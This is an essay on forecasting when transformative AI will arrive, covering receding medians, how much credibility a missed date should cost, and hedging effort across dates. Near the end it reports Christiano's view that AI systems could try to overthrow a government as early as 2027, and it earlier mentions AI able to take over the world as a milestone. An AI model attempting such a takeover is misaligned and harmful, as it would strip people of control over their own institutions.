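One might expect a forecast date to get closer as time passes. With a long tail, it may stay about as far away or even get further away. If nothing has happened after $t$ years, the new median $m$ is the date that splits the remaining probability in half:

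$$F(m)=\frac{1+F(t)}{2}.$$

The table applies this to a lognormal forecast with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 1. For comparison, it shows a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 3 years. All medians are in years from the original forecast.

| Years without arrival | Lognormal median | Wait still expected | Bell-curve median | Wait still expected |
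|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 20.6 | 0.6 |

A forecaster who uses a bell curve is confident about roughly when AI will arrive, so the expected wait gets shorter with each year that passes without it. If the forecaster is instead unsure whether AI is easy or hard to build, and so uses a lognormal curve, each such year makes it more likely that AI is hard, and after ten years the expected wait is still almost as long as at the start.

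The forecaster in the table moves the date only because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, though to an outsider the repeated delays can look like evasion. If a forecaster publishes the whole curve in advance, readers can calculate how far the median should move and ask for an explanation if it moves further. On the curve through Ord's three points, reaching 2038 without transformative AI would move his median to the early 2060s. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was late 2030, and it would move to early 2033 if the event he was forecasting had not happened by January 2029.

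Well-calibrated forecasters can expect their median to recede, as long as they expect the average change in any probability to be zero. In the lognormal example, the chance that AI arrives within 20 years starts at 76%. If five years pass without AI, the chance of arrival by the same date falls to 68%. If AI arrives during those five years, which has a 24% chance, the probability rises to 100%, so the changes cancel out on average. A forecaster with a long tail should expect to make a small revision towards later dates, with a lower chance of a large revision towards earlier ones.

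### What a quiet year proves

Ord worries that a named year will pass without incident and that people will then dismiss whoever mentioned it, along with the wider community they belong to. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported a scenario as a sharp prediction. How much credibility a forecaster *should* lose depends on the probability behind the date. If one forecaster gave AI a probability $p$ of arriving by the date and a rival gave it $q$, a miss multiplies the odds in the first forecaster's favour by

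$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the rival gave a 5% chance of arrival by a date that then passed without it. If a forecaster had given 27%, the chance of arrival by the peak of Kokotajlo's old curve, a reader should multiply the odds that this forecaster is the better guide by 0.73/0.95, or 0.77. A reader who had trusted the two equally would now put that chance at 43%. If the forecaster had given 65%, the top of the November range for the end of 2027, the factor would be 0.37 and the chance would fall to 27%. It would take almost four separate misses at 27% to lower the odds as much as one miss at 65%.

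If transformative AI arrives by the date, the first forecaster's odds rise 5.4-fold if they gave it a 27% chance and 13-fold if they gave it 65%. If 2027 passes without it, that would be weak evidence against someone who only warned that it might come that early, but fairly strong evidence against someone who called it likely.

Public reactions don't follow this arithmetic, and critics sometimes declare a forecast wrong before its date. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene translation of Lovely's article in MIT Technology Review, describes the reaction after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. The White House adviser David Sacks declared that predictions of doom had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said much the same about imminent AGI. But hardly any forecaster had given AGI much chance of arriving by the summer of 2025, so its absence was very weak evidence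 against their forecasts.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, treated GPT-5 as evidence about the pace of progress. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. That didn't happen, and there were no very large jumps. Progress was still perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

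A result like this can be stronger evidence than another year without AGI. If the very fast view had given an eight-hour horizon by August a 50% chance and the ordinary view had given it 2%, missing it would roughly halve the odds of the very fast view relative to the ordinary one.

Ord's own forecast will be harder to grade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie each one to an objective measure and set a deadline. Ord's milestone, AGI, has no such measure. He compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from the valley and plan for it, but once they are inside, they can't say which step took them into it.

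One reader objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as AI that could take over the world or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, are vague and differ a lot from one another. People might argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord agreed that the examples are vague and might not happen at the same time, but he saw no precise definition that would serve his purpose. It is easier to check whether AI can replace 99% of remote workers, but a planner would then need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline that matters. Humans might also keep the last 1% of jobs for legal or personal reasons unrelated to AI's abilities.

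This is a fair defence of the milestone, but it means nobody will be able to score "2038" precisely. Forecasters can partly make up for this by also predicting smaller, observable events. A new project involving Tetlock does this for disasters. It forecasts the chance that AI will cause losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives upwards, in the hope that forecasters can learn something about the larger cases from the smaller ones.

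### Planning for several dates at once

Ord thinks policymakers are likely to make two mistakes when given a wide range of dates. One is to take the range as permission to believe whichever date within it suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The other is to wait until the experts agree, since by then there may be time only for crude emergency measures. Ord later added that a town with a year's warning needs an evacuation plan, while a town with ten years can build earthworks to divert the lava, and that the mayor should start on both.

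He recommends hedging towards early arrival, which means putting more effort into it than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared. A simple model gives a sense of how much more. Suppose that early arrival has probability $p$, and that doubling the effort devoted to either case always adds the same benefit, but the benefit is $w$ times as large for early arrival. The best share of effort for early arrival is

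$$s=\frac{pw}{pw+1-p}.$$

If early arrival has a 20% chance and preparing for it does as much good as preparing for later dates, the share for early arrival is 20%. If preparing for early arrival does three times as much good, the share rises to 43%, which still leaves more than half for later dates. With the same threefold benefit and a 50% chance of early arrival, the share would be 75%.

Ord thinks governments do much too little of this hedging. He suspects that some people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

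One commenter accepted Ord's wide distributions but still thought most people in the field should focus on early dates. The commenter gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter argued that early scenarios are more dangerous, that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that most of the work would still be useful if AI came later. In the model, these are reasons for a high $w$. Another reader doubted that such work does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies also use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward.

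The case for slow projects depends on how much the risk of being too late reduces their value. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write and publish it, and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, but he is now very glad he wrote it. That is only one case, and an author whose book came too late would feel differently, but the 80% estimate doesn't depend on his experience.

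More generally, suppose a slow project is worthless if AI arrives first, while a quick alternative is certain to pay off in time.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Share of the slow project's value that survives | How many times as valuable it must be to beat the quick one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, over five years) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% (Kokotajlo in early 2026, over five years) | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
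| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Two slow projects clear even the higher bars, though neither would have looked impressive after three years. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

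However, work on AI safety is probably more valuable now than it will be later, because fewer people are doing it now. If this doubles the value of the quick project, every figure in the last column doubles too. Ord notes that this effect can be larger than the risk of being too late. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best option about half the time after considering them.

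A longer wait also changes which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least one more change of president, and different companies may lead the field. China will have had 13 years under American export controls to build its own chip industry. A strategy that depends on good relations with today's officials and executives would then lose much of its value, so Ord would be less willing to compromise his principles to maintain those relations.

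Ord thinks the combined effort should cover every plausible date, but no one person has to prepare for all of them. Someone with a chance to influence a law next month should take it, and someone who could spend a decade building an institution can do that.

### Does the evidence now justify a narrower range?

The AI Futures Project's November forecast weakens Ord's second argument, because his best example of a wide distribution now has much of its probability in a single year. Whether others should narrow their forecasts depends on how strong the new evidence is.

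The curve through Ord's three points gives transformative AI about a 4% chance of arriving before 2028. Raising that to 35% requires evidence that is about 13 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and raising it to 65% requires evidence about 45 times as likely. The November forecast is about AI that equals top experts, which would probably come a little before AI that meets Ord's definition, so these factors are somewhat too high for that forecast.

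METR's published findings do not seem to be strong enough evidence on their own. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the annual gain in Anthropic's combined benchmark score rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025. But the size of the speed-up depended heavily on METR's assumptions, and AI's share of it was a guess. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra, who expects very fast progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs much more, and better, concrete evidence.

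METR's researchers could reasonably hold a narrower forecast than their readers, because they saw what Anthropic removed. Readers should therefore give the researchers' judgement some weight, but they can't check how much it deserves.

The AI Futures Project's record is also a reason for caution about narrow ranges. In April, soon after Ord's essay appeared, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report implied an acceleration that had been very unlikely even under their most aggressive model. After such a surprise, forecasters should be slow to narrow their range around the new date, though this surprise makes early arrival more likely.

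Ord's first argument still holds, because informed people continue to disagree. Naam, for example, read that autumn's data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that the fast forecasts were badly wrong. Even a reader who mostly sides with the fast forecasters should keep some probability on much later dates. In the earlier example with medians of 4 and 20 years, giving the fast forecaster 90% of the weight produces a median of 4.3 years, barely later than the fast forecaster's 4, but raises the upper end of the 80% interval from 7.6 to 11.7 years.

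A forecaster can also give a narrow forecast for one milestone and a broad one for a later milestone. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He argued that METR's finding that research had roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but that a shortage could still come later. Many improvements to algorithms may also depend on ever larger training runs. In a revision six days later, Davidson made his update on automation depend on taking METR's report at face value.

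Suppose AI is certain to automate AI research at the end of 2027. Suppose also that this has a 40% chance of causing an explosion that brings transformative AI within a year, and that otherwise the wait follows the lognormal curve with a median of 10 years. The median date for transformative AI is then autumn 2031, and the date by which it is 90% likely to have arrived is in 2054. Raising the chance of an explosion to 60% moves the median to before the end of 2028, but the 90% date is still 2047.

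Some of the people most alarmed in November gave planning advice close to Ord's. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he and Ord would divide effort differently. In the hedging model, increasing the chance of early arrival from 20% to just under 50% raises the share of effort devoted to it from 43% to almost 75%.

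Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, saw a risk that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and even succeed. He thought companies should probably slow down immediately, until they have the security and risk management to stop when it matters most. A slowdown would help people prepare for the earliest dates in the distribution, and it would also change the distribution itself. If it moved probability from 2027 into the 2030s, books, institutions and new fields of research would be more likely to have an effect before transformative AI arrives. So a planner can support an immediate slowdown and still begin a ten-year project.

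### How to state a range

Wide ranges are hard to explain to the public. One of Ord's readers told friends that AI's arrival "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most of them thought this pathetically vague. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters think AI will probably arrive before 2040 and can't rule out a date before 2030.

This phrasing is short and gives two dates, so listeners are less likely to remember only one. The curve through Ord's own points gives a chance of about 14% before 2030 and about 53% before 2040, but "can't rule out" would also describe 1%, and "probably" would also describe 90%. Adding the numbers takes only a few more words: "about a one in seven chance before 2030, and slightly better than even before 2040".

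Another reader proposed giving three dates, for probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. American colleges report the middle half of their students' test scores this way, and families seem to understand it. The first reader replied that more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing. But three dates are a reasonable minimum for a written forecast. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander gave 2027, 2034 and 2045 for AGI and explained what would have to happen for each part of the range to be right. AGI might come early if AI speeds up its own development, or late if existing systems can't learn continuously or computing power runs short around 2028. He left 25% for dates after 2045, mostly in case he was fundamentally wrong, and partly because some smart people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. Because he gave these reasons, a reader who disagrees with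 one can tell which part of the range to change.

Alexander also distinguished AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge work from AI that actually does half of it. He gave a 25% chance that the gap between them would be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it would be under 10. Someone choosing a career may care more about when AI actually does half of knowledge work than about when AGI arrives.

Ord acknowledges that forecasters disagree about timelines, but he thinks a wide range still rules things out. For example, Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve ran past 2050 but gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033, which someone with no information couldn't have claimed. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), by contrast, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless" and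 so we learn little about the world from them.

A range is more helpful when it is connected to a decision. The Irish Times asked, half in jest, why anyone should pay into a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030. Someone who put the chance at exactly 10% would still have a 90% chance of living past 2030, so most of the reason to save would remain. An official could ask how likely AI is to arrive within a presidential term, and a student could ask how likely it is to arrive before graduation. A forecaster can also say at the start how the date would move if nothing happened for a while. With the lognormal curve, the forecaster would say, "My median is ten years from now, and if nothing has happened in five years, it will be almost nine years from then."
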